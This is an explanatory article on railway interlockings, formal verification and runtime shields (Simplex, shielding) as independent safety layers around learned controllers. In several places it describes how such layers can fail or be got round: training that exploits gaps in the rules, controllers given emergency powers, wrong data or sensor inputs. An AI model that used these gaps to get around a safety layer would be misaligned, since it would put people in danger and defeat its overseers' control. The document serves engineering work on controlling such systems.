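# Independent safety interlocks around learned controllers: what railway signalling shows

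## What is a railway interlocking, and what would one do around a learned controller?

A railway interlocking is the part of a signalling system that decides whether a train may safely enter a stretch of track with junctions or crossings. A person or a computer requests a path for a train. The interlocking checks the position of the movable rails, the presence of other trains and the paths it has already granted, then grants or refuses the request. It does not plan the traffic, and it applies the same checks whether a person or a computer sent the request. Engineers have built systems of this kind since the 1840s. The same arrangement, in which a simple system can refuse what a complicated one requests, is an obvious candidate for keeping machine-learned controllers of trains, power grids and other infrastructure within safe limits.

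Railways need interlockings because trains take a long distance to stop and cannot steer. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains that steel wheels on steel rails have, on average, about an eighth of the friction that road vehicles have, so a train's braking distance can be much longer than the distance its driver can see. The driver therefore relies on trackside equipment to keep the way ahead clear and to send the train down the right line.

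### The equipment at a junction

Points (a switch, in American usage) are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. A motor usually moves them, and a mechanical lock holds them in place so they cannot shift under a train. Signals show drivers whether they may proceed or must stop. A signal that guards points shows stop unless somebody has obtained permission for a train to pass it. Track detection reports whether a section of track is occupied. A track circuit does this by feeding a low voltage into the two rails at one end of a section, and the current holds a relay closed at the other end. A train's axles connect the rails and short the circuit, so the relay opens and the section reads as occupied. An axle counter instead compares the number of axles that entered a section with the number that left.

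A route ties these things together. It is a path between two signals that the interlocking reserves and locks for one train.

At a small junction, for example, a main line and a branch meet at points P in track section J, and a single track runs from there to the next signal. Signal S1 guards the main-line approach and signal S2 guards the branch. Routes R1 and R2 start at S1 and S2 respectively, and both run through J to the next signal. The two routes need P in different positions, and two trains must never occupy J at once.

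The track circuit is an example of fail-safe design. A cut wire or a dead power supply also stops the current, so the section reads as occupied and trains wait. Signal engineers call this a right-side failure, meaning one that disrupts the service but puts nobody in danger. A wrong-side failure leaves trains less protected than they should be. Track circuits can fail this way too, because heavy rust or dirt on the rails can insulate the axles, and then a section with a train in it reads as clear. For this reason, according to Pachl, most railways require a minimum amount of traffic over each track circuit, typically one movement a day. After a longer gap, the next train has to go slowly enough to stop short of anything the driver sees, unless staff can confirm by other means that the section is empty. So "fail-safe" doesn't mean that every failure is safe. Designers arrange for the likely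 failures to stop trains, and they write operating rules for the rest.

All of this depends on the railway having a safe state, a condition it can always fall back to without harm, which is usually all trains stopped. *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996), a doctoral thesis on British signalling software, contrasts this with an aircraft in flight, which has no such state.

### One route, from request to release

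Suppose a main-line train is approaching S1, which shows red. The signaller requests R1 by pressing a button at S1 on a panel that depicts the track, and then a button at the next signal beyond the junction. Bickell, who described British signalling equipment for the trade magazine Rail Engineer, says this entrance-exit method became standard for large signalling centres in the 1960s. On later systems, the signaller uses a cursor on a screen instead.

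The interlocking first tests whether R1 is available. In Solid State Interlocking, the British Rail computer system that Morley analysed, every request has its own rule with a list of conditions and a list of actions. Translated to this junction, the rule for R1 would run roughly as follows:

> If P is already in the main-line position or is free to move there, and no conflicting route holds J, then mark R1 as set, command P to the main-line position, and lock J for R1.

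The computer runs the rule without interruption, so two requests cannot both pass the test before either has taken the lock. If any condition fails, the interlocking discards the request and no trackside equipment moves.

Locking only reserves the track. S1 still shows red while the motor moves P across. Before S1 may clear, the interlocking checks that:

1. P lies in the main-line position, electrical contacts confirm it, and the lock is holding.
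2. No conflicting route has a lock on the same track. R2 is the obvious conflict, and a route through J in the opposite direction would be another.
3. S2 shows red.
4. Track detection reports J clear, along with the track beyond it up to the next signal. Many railways add a margin past that signal, called an overlap, in case a train brakes late.
5. Nothing on the branch can run into the side of the train. A red light at S2 is enough to hold a train with a driver in it. Against parked wagons that might roll away, the railway needs points that turn them aside or a device that derails them.

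The second check is an instance of a general principle, which the computer scientists James, Moller and Roggenbach, in *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, write as a logical formula. In slightly simplified notation, for any two different routes r and r′ and any track segment t:

> if t is part of r and t is part of r′, then not (r is set and r′ is set).

For the junction, this is "not (R1 is set and R2 is set)". The formula is an invariant, meaning it must hold in every state the system can reach. The three worked with the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, which has about 350 safety principles of this general kind, so the formula is a small sample of what an interlocking must satisfy.

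Once the checks pass, S1 changes from red to yellow or green and the train proceeds. If the signaller cancels R1 when the train is already close, S1 goes back to red, but the train may be unable to stop, so P must not move in front of it. Many railways prevent this with approach locking, which keeps the route locked after a cancellation if the train has come near enough for the driver to see the signal change. Others lock the route fully from the moment the signal clears.

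After the train passes S1, the signal returns to red and P stays locked under the train. The interlocking then releases the sections behind the train one by one, in the order of travel. Sections ahead of the train also read as clear, so releasing every clear section would unlock track the train was about to enter. Each section therefore stays locked until the one before it has been released. When J is free, a request for R2 can succeed, and S2 can clear once the track up to the next signal is empty.

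### From levers to software

This logic has been implemented in three technologies. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates mechanical interlockings from 1843, electrical relay versions from 1929 and computer-based ones from 1978. In a mechanical interlocking, steel bars blocked a lever if moving it would have conflicted with another. Relay circuits later did the same job, as software now does. Solid State Interlocking, a computer-based system, first controlled conventional signals at Leamington Spa on 8 September 1985, and *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (Rail Engineer, 2025) puts the number still in service worldwide at 600.

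With software interlockings, a manufacturer writes one generic program and adapts it to each location with configuration data, which consists of tables recording the routes there, the points each route needs and the other routes it excludes. The generic program in Solid State Interlocking takes up only about 20,000 bytes. Whether the junction at P is safe depends mostly on the data.

### Who requests, who grants and who brakes

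A modern railway separates three jobs. A signaller or a train supervision computer decides which train should go first and sends requests to the interlocking. The interlocking grants or refuses them. On board, automatic train protection applies the brakes if the driver exceeds the permitted speed or the movement authority, the permission to travel to a stated point.

The on-board layer exists because an interlocking can turn a signal red but cannot make a driver obey it. Where train protection works alongside lineside signals, equipment on the track sends data to a train approaching a red signal at the start of its braking distance. The train's computer then calculates the maximum speed allowed at each point from there on and brakes if the driver exceeds it. A driver who still passes the signal does so slowly enough for the train to stop within the overlap. Automatic train protection does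 not check the interlocking's decision, so if the interlocking wrongly cleared S1, the train would receive a valid authority to proceed and the computer would not brake.

Engineers apply much less strict safety requirements to the requesting layer than to the interlocking, as Solid State Interlocking shows. Three processors run the interlocking program side by side and vote on every output, and the system disconnects a processor that the other two outvote. Two separate panel processors handle the signaller's panel, the display and any automatic route-setting computer. Morley classes their tasks as not safety critical, and there are two so that the service keeps running if one breaks down. The timing also protects the interlocking, because requests wait in a queue and the program takes one only when its regular polling of signals, points and track circuits leaves time to spare.

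Bickell gives a similar example from the relay era, when a signal box might control an interlocking many miles away over a "non-vital" data link, meaning one that safety does not depend on. If the link garbled a request for R1 into a request for R2, the interlocking would run its checks for R2. The worst result would be delay, because either R2 would be safe at that moment and the wrong train would go first, or it would be unsafe and nothing would happen. Railway standards therefore require the highest grade of dependability from the interlocking and much less from whatever sends it requests.

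This argument holds only while the interlocking is working. When a failure stops a signal from clearing, staff can authorise a driver to pass it at red. According to Pachl, if the display shows that the route is locked, the operator may trust that the points are in position and need only confirm that the track is clear or order the driver to proceed on sight. The operator is then relying on the display for safety, and a railway that had built its display to the lower standard would be using it for a purpose it was not designed for.

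### A learned controller in the signaller's seat

Computers have sent requests to interlockings for decades. British Rail put a prototype automatic route-setting program into passenger service in 1983. The program compared the timetable with the trains' actual positions and chose which routes to request using rules that programmers had written.

Engineers train a learned controller on data or by trial and error, usually to maximise a score. For the junction at P, they might run a simulated railway millions of times, score each run by the minutes of delay, and adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its choices between R1 and R2 keep the delay low. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and a person may be unable to check it line by line, which is a poor basis for trusting the controller with trains. But James and colleagues describe an interlocking as a safety layer between the track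 and a controller that may be human or automatic, and its logic does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions. If the network requests R2 while R1 holds J, the interlocking discards the request, as it would if a signaller had made it. A proof that the interlocking's rules never allow R1 and R2 together covers every possible sequence of requests, including those nobody thought of, so the engineers would not need to understand the network.

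A learned controller differs from a human signaller in how it comes to make unsafe requests. Morley describes the interlocking's purpose as protecting operators from inadvertently sending trains along conflicting routes, and such human mistakes are occasional and haphazard. But training is a search, so if a gap in the rules lets some odd sequence of requests and cancellations get trains through J faster, training will tend to find and reinforce that sequence, even without malicious intent. It might soon find a gap that signallers have missed for thirty years.

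The central question is whether an independent safety layer can keep a learned controller from causing the harm the layer was built to prevent, whatever the controller does. An interlocking is built to prevent collisions and derailments and little else, so it would let a controller hold the branch train at S2 all afternoon. Even for collisions and derailments, the answer depends on three conditions.

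The layer's rules have to be right, but configuration data is easy to get wrong. Morley reports that some railway authorities found the tables behind it so hard to write correctly that they stopped using them as specifications. Pachl's textbook example contains an error even though it covers a junction with only five sets of points and twelve routes, each of which excludes between seven and eleven of the others. If one route locks out another, the second must also lock out the first. The printed table has route 11-B1 locking out route 12-A1, but the row for 12-A1 names "11-A1", a route that does not exist, instead of 11-B1. If software copied that row literally, nothing in the row would stop 12-A1 from being locked while 11-B1 was set. The points would not prevent this either, because both routes need the same four sets in the same positions.

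The layer needs accurate information. An interlocking relies on reports from track detection and from the contacts on the points. If rust prevents track detection from registering a train standing in J, then J reads as clear, every check for R2 can pass, and a second train can be sent into the first even though the interlocking's rules are correct.

The controller must also have no way to bypass the layer. It must have no connection of its own to the motor at P, but that is the easiest bypass to prevent. A signaller also has powers that the interlocking does not fully check, such as releasing a locked route in an emergency or authorising a driver to pass a red signal. Railways safeguard the use of these powers with time delays, automatic recording and procedures designed for a responsible person at the desk. A learned controller that fully replaced the signaller would have these powers too,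 unless the engineers who connected it had restricted it to ordinary route requests.

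## How is an interlocking proved safe?

A learned controller may send sequences of requests that no signaller would think of, so testing an interlocking on ordinary traffic gives only weak evidence that it is safe with such a controller. Engineers can instead try to prove that no sequence of requests leads to a collision or a derailment. They model the interlocking mathematically, write down the conditions that must always hold, and use a program to check that the model never breaks them. The junction at P is small enough to check by hand.

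### The junction as a model

Six yes-or-no variables are enough:

- *main*: P lies in the main-line position. When this is false, P lies in the branch position.
- *locked*: P is locked.
- *green1* and *green2*: S1 is green, and S2 is green.
- *in1* and *in2*: a train that came past S1 is in section J, and a train that came past S2 is in J.

A state is one combination of values, so the junction has 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states. It starts with both signals red, J clear and P unlocked, and it changes only by these steps:

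| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request R1 | P is unlocked | P moves to the main-line position and locks |
| Request R2 | P is unlocked | P moves to the branch position and locks |
| Clear S1 | P is locked in the main-line position and J is clear | S1 turns green |
| Clear S2 | P is locked in the branch position and J is clear | S2 turns green |
| Train passes S1 | S1 is green | The train is in J and S1 turns red |
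| Train passes S2 | S2 is green | The train is in J and S2 turns red |
| Train leaves J | A train is in J | That train is no longer in J |
| Release P | Both signals are red and J is clear | P unlocks |

This is much simpler than a real junction. P moves instantly, there is no overlap, and nobody can cancel a route once its signal is green. R1 counts as set whenever P is locked in the main-line position, and R2 whenever P is locked in the branch position.

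The safety requirements are two invariants:

> No derailment: in1 implies main, and in2 implies not main.
>
> No collision: not (in1 and in2).

A train in J with P set against it may derail. In a model this small, ruling out derailments also rules out collisions, because P cannot lie both ways at once, but a station with many sections needs "no collision" as a separate requirement. In *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015) wrote much the same two requirements as invariants for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes: no train ever derails, and the heads of two trains are never in the same place.

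### A bug that ordinary testing would miss

Suppose a programmer leaves "J is clear" out of the last row, so that P can unlock as soon as S1 has returned to red. Then this can happen:

1. The controller requests R1. P moves to the main-line position and locks.
2. S1 turns green.
3. A main-line train passes S1 and enters J. S1 turns red.
4. Both signals are red, so P unlocks.
5. The controller requests R2. P is unlocked, so it moves to the branch position under the train.

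Now *in1* is true and *main* is false, which breaks the first invariant. A tester who sends trains through one at a time would see nothing wrong, because the early release does no harm unless another request arrives while the train is still in J. Busard and colleagues write that in real stations, too, a reviewer can easily spot a missing condition on one signal, but errors that depend on several commands close together are much harder to find, and nobody can test all the combinations by hand.

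A model checker is a program that works out every state the model can reach and tests the invariants in each one. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, like the list above. When Busard and colleagues planted errors in the data for Namêche, the checker found them. One error was a wrong locking variable, which let a set of points move under a running train, just as P does here. With the last row corrected, the junction at P can reach only 8 of its 64 states, all of them safe.

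### Proof by induction

A large station has too many states to check one by one, so the engineer uses induction. The engineer shows that the invariants hold at the start, and then that whenever they hold in a state, they still hold after any single step. It follows that they hold after any number of steps.

At the start there is no train in J, so there is nothing to break. For the steps, it helps to write down what a green signal is supposed to mean:

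> green1 implies (locked and main), and green2 implies (locked and not main).

This is still not enough. Take a state with a main-line train in J, P in the main-line position but unlocked, and both signals red. It satisfies everything written down so far. Since P is unlocked, the table allows a request for R2, and P moves under the train. So the proof fails, even though the corrected design is safe. The troublesome state can never occur, because P unlocks only when J is clear, but none of the invariants rules it out, and an induction proof has to deal with every state that the invariants allow. The remedy is to add one more:

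> J occupied implies P locked, that is, (in1 or in2) implies locked.

Now every step goes through:

- Request R1 or R2: P is unlocked beforehand, so J must be clear and both signals must be red. Moving P is harmless.
- Clear S1 or S2: the table requires P to be locked in the right position, which is exactly what a green signal has to mean.
- Train passes S1: the signal was green, so P is locked in the main-line position, as a main-line train in J requires. No branch train can be in J, because P would then have to lie the other way. The argument for S2 is the mirror image.
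- Train leaves J: taking a train away cannot break any of the invariants.
- Release P: both signals are red and J is clear, so nothing requires P to be locked.

With the faulty release rule, the last check fails, because P can unlock with a train in J.

A person or an algorithm has to find the extra invariant. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) proves 25 safety properties of an Italian system that decides when maintenance workers may enter the track. Induction worked directly for 21 of them, and the team had to strengthen the other 4 by hand, much as shown here.

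### Trains must obey signals, but requests can be anything

The row "Train passes S1" depends on the assumption, which Busard and colleagues also make, that trains enter J only at a green signal. Without it the proof fails, because a main-line train that runs past S1 at red can occupy J while P is unlocked, and the next request for R2 then moves P under the train.

A real interlocking would prevent this particular derailment because it also locks points while track detection shows a train on them. But if R2 is set and a branch train is already in J, the interlocking cannot stop a main-line train from passing S1 at red and hitting the branch train. Overlaps and automatic train protection exist for such cases, but the proof does not cover them.

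The two request rows, by contrast, have a condition on P but none on the sender or its earlier requests. The induction covers each step from every state that the invariants allow, so it covers every order and number of requests. This is the strongest reason to expect an interlocking to remain safe when an AI sends the requests. *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025) lists this as a general advantage of formal methods, which also check a system under uses that its designers never intended, while traditional testing easily misses unanticipated inputs.

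The guarantee depends on the table being complete. Suppose the controller is given the signaller's emergency release, and the engineers add a row that lets P unlock at any time. Then "J occupied implies P locked" fails at that row, so the proof no longer holds. The engineers therefore have to list every command the controller can send, and either prove each one safe or remove it.

### Too many states

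Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of conceivable states, a problem known as state explosion. Busard and colleagues checked 132 invariants for Namêche in under fifteen minutes. Seven properties about the order of events were more complicated, and checking them took about 100 hours with the standard program and 10 hours with algorithms the team wrote for the purpose. Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of railway interlocking*, then tried the same model checker on Braine-l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station with 32 routes. It had not finished after a day. When they allowed only 16 of the routes, it still needed six days to compute the reachable states.

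One remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that cannot affect the property being checked. Whether P can move under a train doesn't depend on what happens at a platform two kilometres away. The engineer can also keep the distant equipment in the model but let it behave arbitrarily. If the junction is safe even then, it is safe with the real equipment. This can cause false alarms, because the arbitrary behaviour may include things the real equipment never does.

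Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA*, used this method on software that sets signal colours. They had first tried a theorem prover, which failed to prove the properties they expected. A failed proof may mean that the design is wrong or that an invariant is missing, and the prover does not show which. The team inspected the failures by hand, found actual bugs and corrected the design, but the proof failed again. They then built a reduced model, with the less relevant parts free to do anything, and ran a model checker on it, which found further violations and printed the steps leading to each. *Why does it fail?* (2026) also addresses the difficulty of explaining failed verifications, with a small interlocking as its worked example.

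Another remedy is compositional verification, which cuts the station into parts and proves each part separately. Limbrée and colleagues cut Braine-l'Alleud at its platforms. The danger at the cut is that the left half and the right half each send a train towards the same platform. Two locks per platform prevent it, and the proof runs as follows:

1. Whenever the left half clears a signal towards the platform, lock A is on and lock B is off.
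2. Whenever the right half clears a signal towards the platform, lock B is on and lock A is off.
3. Lock A cannot be both on and off, so the two halves never clear their signals at the same time.

A model checker proves the first two statements on the separate halves, and the third needs only logic. The whole procedure took about 28 seconds for four such pairs of statements, compared with 1,242 seconds on the undivided station.

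Haxthausen, Fantechi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Compositional Verification of Interlocking Systems*, took the cutting much further. They divide a network until every piece is either plain track or a single set of points with its surroundings, and they verified those few patterns once and for all in under three seconds. To verify a new line, a program only has to cut it up correctly:

| Network | Routes | Verified whole | Cut into known pieces |
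|---|---|---|---|
| Danish line with 8 stations | 179 | 22,863 s (over 6 hours) | 1.5 s |
| Piéton station, Belgium | 48 | 49,813 s (nearly 14 hours) | 0.5 s |

The smaller network took twice as long, so the number of routes is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. These speeds also come with two restrictions. Haxthausen and colleagues leave out flank protection, where points outside a route divert a train that has passed a red signal, because a cut could separate those points from the track they protect. They also require a network without loops. *Formal Verification of Railway Interlockings* (2025) proposes a library of larger reusable pieces.

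A third group of remedies replaces the list of states with a logical formula. In bounded model checking, a program writes "the junction starts in its initial state, takes k legal steps and ends in a bad state" as one long formula. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For the faulty junction, it finds a solution at k = 5, which is the five-step sequence above. If no solution exists, the engineer knows only that the junction cannot reach a bad state within k steps.

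k-induction turns this into a full proof. Instead of assuming that the invariants hold in one state, it assumes that they hold in k states in a row and shows that they hold in the next. At the junction, k = 2 is enough to prove safety without the extra invariant. The troublesome state, with a train in J and P unlocked, satisfies the original invariants, but no legal step leads into it from another state that satisfies them, so it can never be the second of two. An algorithm called IC3 goes about it differently and constructs the missing invariants automatically. With a version of it, Limbrée and colleagues checked ten invariants on the undivided 32-route model in 80 seconds.

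### SafeCap on live British projects

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these trials on working railways. Their tool, SafeCap, reads the track plan and the data files that British signalling engineers write for Solid State Interlocking, and proves invariants by induction. A typical interlocking has about 50 invariants to maintain and 10,000 possible updates to its state, which requires half a million small proofs, far fewer than its roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states. On a 16-core PC, SafeCap checked an interlocking with 64 routes in 3 seconds. One with 190 routes and unusually complicated data took 265 seconds and 67 gigabytes of memory.

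The SafeCap tool checks an interlocking against 55 signalling principles, which experts designed to keep the risk acceptable. One principle requires every track section over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking commands those points to a new position. SafeCap does not try to prove directly that trains will never collide. Iliasov and colleagues call that almost hopeless, because drivers misjudge their braking and railways sometimes deliberately let two trains share a platform.

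Between about 2020 and 2022, the team verified 26 British interlockings. Six were trials in which the tool consistently found known errors, some planted and some genuine, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking takes. The other 20 belonged to live projects. The violations that SafeCap reported were of four kinds:

- Plain errors, which engineers had to correct.
- Vulnerabilities, where the data is safe only because of conditions elsewhere in the layout.
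- Intentional violations, for example to let a train shunt in a siding without the signaller.
- False positives, where the data was correct but the tool's invariants were too crude to show it.

The vulnerabilities come from shortcuts taken when computing power was scarce. The data often tests one condition and infers others from it. For instance, if a route always releases its sections in order, the data only needs to test the last one. An engineer who later edits something apparently unrelated can invalidate the inference without noticing.

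The intentional violations are the more worrying group for a learned controller. Iliasov and colleagues explain that signalling cannot fully protect trains where they couple together or share a platform, so the railway relies on competent staff and operating procedures. If an optimiser replaced the staff, no interlocking check would stop it from making an unsafe move in those places.

The paper gives no count for each kind of finding, so it does not show how many dangerous errors would have reached the track without SafeCap. In 2022 SafeCap was only advisory, and engineers still did all the manual checks and tests. The team was preparing a safety case for replacing some of those checks and tests.

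### The B method and Paris Line 14

Model checkers and SafeCap examine an existing design. With the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, engineers develop the program and its proof together. They begin with an abstract description that states the variables, operations and invariants. Then they refine it by replacing it with more detailed versions until one is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it.

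For the junction, the abstract version might have one variable, *holder*, with the value "R1", "R2" or "nobody". The detailed version stores two bits, *locked* and *main*. A linking statement connects the two versions, so that *holder* is R1 exactly when P is locked in the main-line position. The tools then generate proof obligations, which are small theorems that the engineers must prove. For example, they would have to prove that whenever the detailed program grants R2, the abstract description also allows it. If every obligation holds at every level, the final program inherits the safety of the first description.

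The best-known product of this method is the safety software of Paris Metro Line 14, the first fully automated line in the city's network. The software provides automatic train protection. Among other functions, it locates trains, supervises their speed and braking, and communicates with the interlocking. As ter Beek and colleagues recount, the project produced over 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. Provers settled more than 90% of the obligations automatically, and engineers proved 8.1%, roughly 2,250, by hand. A code generator then translated the B into the programming language Ada. The engineers tested the integrated system but ran no unit tests on the safety-critical parts. The program for the later shuttle at Roissy airport was larger, at 183,000 lines, and the share of manual proofs fell to 3.3%.

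Ter Beek and colleagues give no count of faults on Line 14 since it opened, so their history cannot settle whether proof adequately replaced unit tests. It does show that the industry kept using the method. Siemens reused the Line 14 framework for the Canarsie Line in New York and concluded that the total cost was lower than with conventional development. Alstom applied B in a signalling product that now runs on more than 100 metro lines. This is respectable evidence, although most of it comes from people who work with these methods. The historians also know of no published account of a railway project where formal methods failed, and they suspect that such failures go unreported.

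### Checking the data

The proofs for Line 14 concern a program, but an interlocking's safety also depends on its configuration data. SafeCap deals with this by proving the site's data itself. A cheaper method, data validation, treats the tables as fixed facts and checks them against general rules. One such rule would be:

> For all routes r and r′: if r excludes r′, then r′ excludes r.

This would have caught the mistake in Pachl's textbook table, and so would a simpler check that every route named in the table exists.

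The B language suits these rules because it can express statements about sets and relations directly. Railway companies used to write a separate checking program for each line and rewrite it whenever a rule changed. With a general tool, they only have to edit the rule. Ter Beek and colleagues report that when Siemens tested one such tool on data with three planted errors, it found four errors, including one that had not been planted. Data validation has since become standard practice for metros and main lines. It is needed because wrong data can put trains at risk. In 2019, a wrong speed value in the data let a French high-speed train cross points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h.

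Cimatti and colleagues combine generic proof with data checking. They prove the program correct for every configuration that satisfies certain constraints, however many signals or track sections it has. Engineers then only have to check that each new site's data satisfies the constraints. But someone must write the constraints and the harder invariants in a form general enough for all sites. For the Italian track-access system, the fastest version of the method took only about eight minutes to prove all 25 properties.

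### What a proof leaves out

Ter Beek (2025) notes that all of these tools check a model of the system rather than the system itself, and check only the requirements that somebody has stated.

Both limits apply to the junction at P. If an engineer deletes "J is clear" from the row for clearing S1, the signal can turn green again behind the first main-line train, and a second one can run into the back of it. Every step of the induction proof still holds, because the "no collision" invariant only forbids a main-line train and a branch train in J together. The model records whether a main-line train is in J, but not how many, so when the second train enters, *in1* is already true and the model's state doesn't change. Adding the requirement "green1 implies J clear" makes the proof fail and exposes the mistake, but somebody has to think of that requirement first. Railway engineers can draw on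 long experience to list their requirements, but engineers building a new kind of controller for other infrastructure may not have that experience.

A model's results also depend on assumptions about equipment. The junction model uses the same variable for a train being in J and for track detection reporting it, which amounts to assuming that detection is always right. Iliasov and colleagues list the conditions under which a SafeCap result is valid, among them that installers have placed the equipment according to the plan and wired the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the data. SafeCap checks how the interlocking computes its responses, and a separate safety case must cover whether the hardware reads its inputs and transmits its commands correctly. Cimatti and colleagues use their own tools to generate both the model they verify and the C code that runs on the railway, but they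 have not yet proved that the two behave identically.

Event-B, a version of the B method, helps expose such assumptions because engineers use it to model the trains and equipment as well as the software. In a project for the New York subway, engineers used it to identify assumptions about how the subsystems behave, which they could then pass on to the people responsible. Recording an assumption in this way gives someone the job of checking whether it is true.

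Finally, the verification tool itself may contain errors. An error that makes it miss a violation is dangerous because the result looks the same as a successful proof. Some data validation projects therefore repeat the check with a second, independent tool, and railway standards also set requirements for the tools.

### AI drafts and an independent checker decides

People must still do much of the remaining work, which includes turning written requirements into formal ones, finding missing invariants and interpreting failures. Large language models can do some of this. The safety argument is similar to the one for the interlocking, in that a simple, independent system rejects any wrong proposal from an unreliable one.

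A language model can safely suggest invariants and proofs because the prover checks every step. Suppose a model suggests "J occupied implies P locked" for the junction. If the suggestion is false, it fails the check and wastes a little computing time. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to be useful for such tasks as proposing invariants about conflicting routes, but they do not expect anyone to put the models inside the safety-critical equipment.

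The prover's check is weaker for requirements. Suppose the language model translates "trains must not collide in J" as "not (in1 and in2)". The formula is well formed and the prover confirms it, but collisions from behind are still possible. No prover can detect this error, because it lies in what the engineers asked it to prove. Only a person who compares the formula with the intended meaning, or a second requirement that happens to cover the gap, can reveal it.

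*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes an attempt at the French company Clearsy that involves both kinds of task. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped extract 147 rules from the specifications of the European Train Control System, a standard for train protection, and drafted formal versions of some of them. Human reviewers are to check every draft, and a solver applies the rules to track data. The team ran 42 rules on a test layout with planted errors. Seven showed violations, each matching a planted error, 28 showed none, and 7 had no relevant data to check.

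Claude also produced drafts that looked plausible but were wrong. Some confused positions along one stretch of track with positions in the whole network, and others misstated the minimum distance between trackside transmitters. The solver or a reviewer caught these errors. In the one rejection that Lecomte and Germain document in detail, a railway simulator rejected a scenario Claude had written because two checksums were missing. That fault has little to do with whether trains would be safe.

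Much therefore depends on human review, and Lecomte and Germain had not finished theirs or published how many drafts the reviewers rejected. They also report that only 43 of the 147 rules can be checked from track data alone, and that they had written 22 of those. The solver would not detect an error that falls under one of the missing rules, whether a person or an AI had made it.

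## How can a learned controller be held to a proved limit while it runs?

An interlocking can safely discard a request because nothing at the junction moves when it does. A learned controller that drives a train needs a different kind of safety layer, because the train keeps rolling even when the layer rejects a command. The layer must have a replacement command ready and issue it early enough to prevent an accident.

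### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complicated one

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, built such a layer so that engineers could replace a factory's control software without stopping the plant, a problem unrelated to machine learning. The usual protection against computer faults was to run the same program on several computers and take the majority output, which makes upgrades awkward. Upgrading one computer out of three has no effect, because the other two outvote it. If engineers upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output becomes the majority.

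The Simplex design monitors the plant instead of comparing outputs. It divides the plant's states into three groups. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are those required for normal work, and hazardous states lie in between. A new controller may compute its commands in any way, as long as the plant stays in operational states. If the plant leaves them, a simple, trusted controller takes over.

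The gap between operational and mishap states must be wide enough for the backup controller to take over in time. The three-computer version of Simplex can take up to two of the longest sampling periods to replace a controller that breaks the rules. A train moving at 30 m/s with one-second sampling periods could travel up to 60 m before the backup takes control.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. They reported that these changes could improve control of the pendulum but never degrade it.

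A later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), gives a rule for switching to a backup controller. Before carrying out each command from the complicated controller, the system works out which state it would lead to. If the backup could still keep the plant stable from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes control. Nobody has to judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible when it comes from a neural network. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

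The backup can keep the plant running instead of stopping it. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, but a second controller can keep it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complicated, but its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can handle.

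Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complicated software do not corrupt the backup or the switching software, and that the backup runs on time and works correctly despite those faults. They can do this without understanding the complicated controller. Sha's examples of unverifiable controllers include a hospital patient pressing a button for more morphine, so a neural network would also fit the scheme.

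### Computing the safe set

To use Simplex, somebody has to work out the states from which the backup can still recover. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing the whole safety layer, which they call a shield, from a formal safety requirement.

The calculation treats the plant as a game. In each turn the controller picks an action, and an opponent then picks the worst response that the plant could make. The algorithm runs as follows:

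1. Let W be the set of all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove from W every state in which each available action has some possible response that leads out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible responses all stay in W.

In symbols, one pass of step 2 is:

> Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : there is an action a such that every possible next state is in Wᵢ }

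With a finite number of states, the procedure must end, because each pass either removes a state or is the last.

Take a train that moves in steps towards a limit it must not pass. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 blocks per step. In each step the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the train then moves at the new speed. A moving train may also slide one extra block, and the controller can't tell in advance whether it will. The table gives the smallest number of blocks that the train must have left for its state to remain in W:

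| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| After pass 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Pass 1 keeps the state with speed 3 and 3 blocks left, because a train in that state can brake to speed 2 and, even if it slides, end exactly at the limit. But a train that slides would then be at speed 2 with no blocks left. Pass 1 has removed that state, so pass 2 removes the first state as well.

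The shield's rules follow from the last row. At speed 2 with 5 blocks left, the shield lets the controller brake or keep its speed, since at worst it will be at speed 2 with 2 blocks left. The shield blocks acceleration, because at speed 3 the controller would have only 1 or 2 blocks left and would need 5.

The theorem is short:

If the plant starts in W and the shield replaces every disallowed action with an allowed one, the plant never reaches a forbidden state, whatever the controller does.

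The proof is an induction like the one for the junction at P. W contains no forbidden states, every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the plant in W.

This guarantee is certain for the model, but it holds for a real plant only if the model includes every response the plant can make, the shield has the correct current state, and every command passes through the shield before taking effect. Getting the correct state is much harder if a neural network has to estimate it from camera images.

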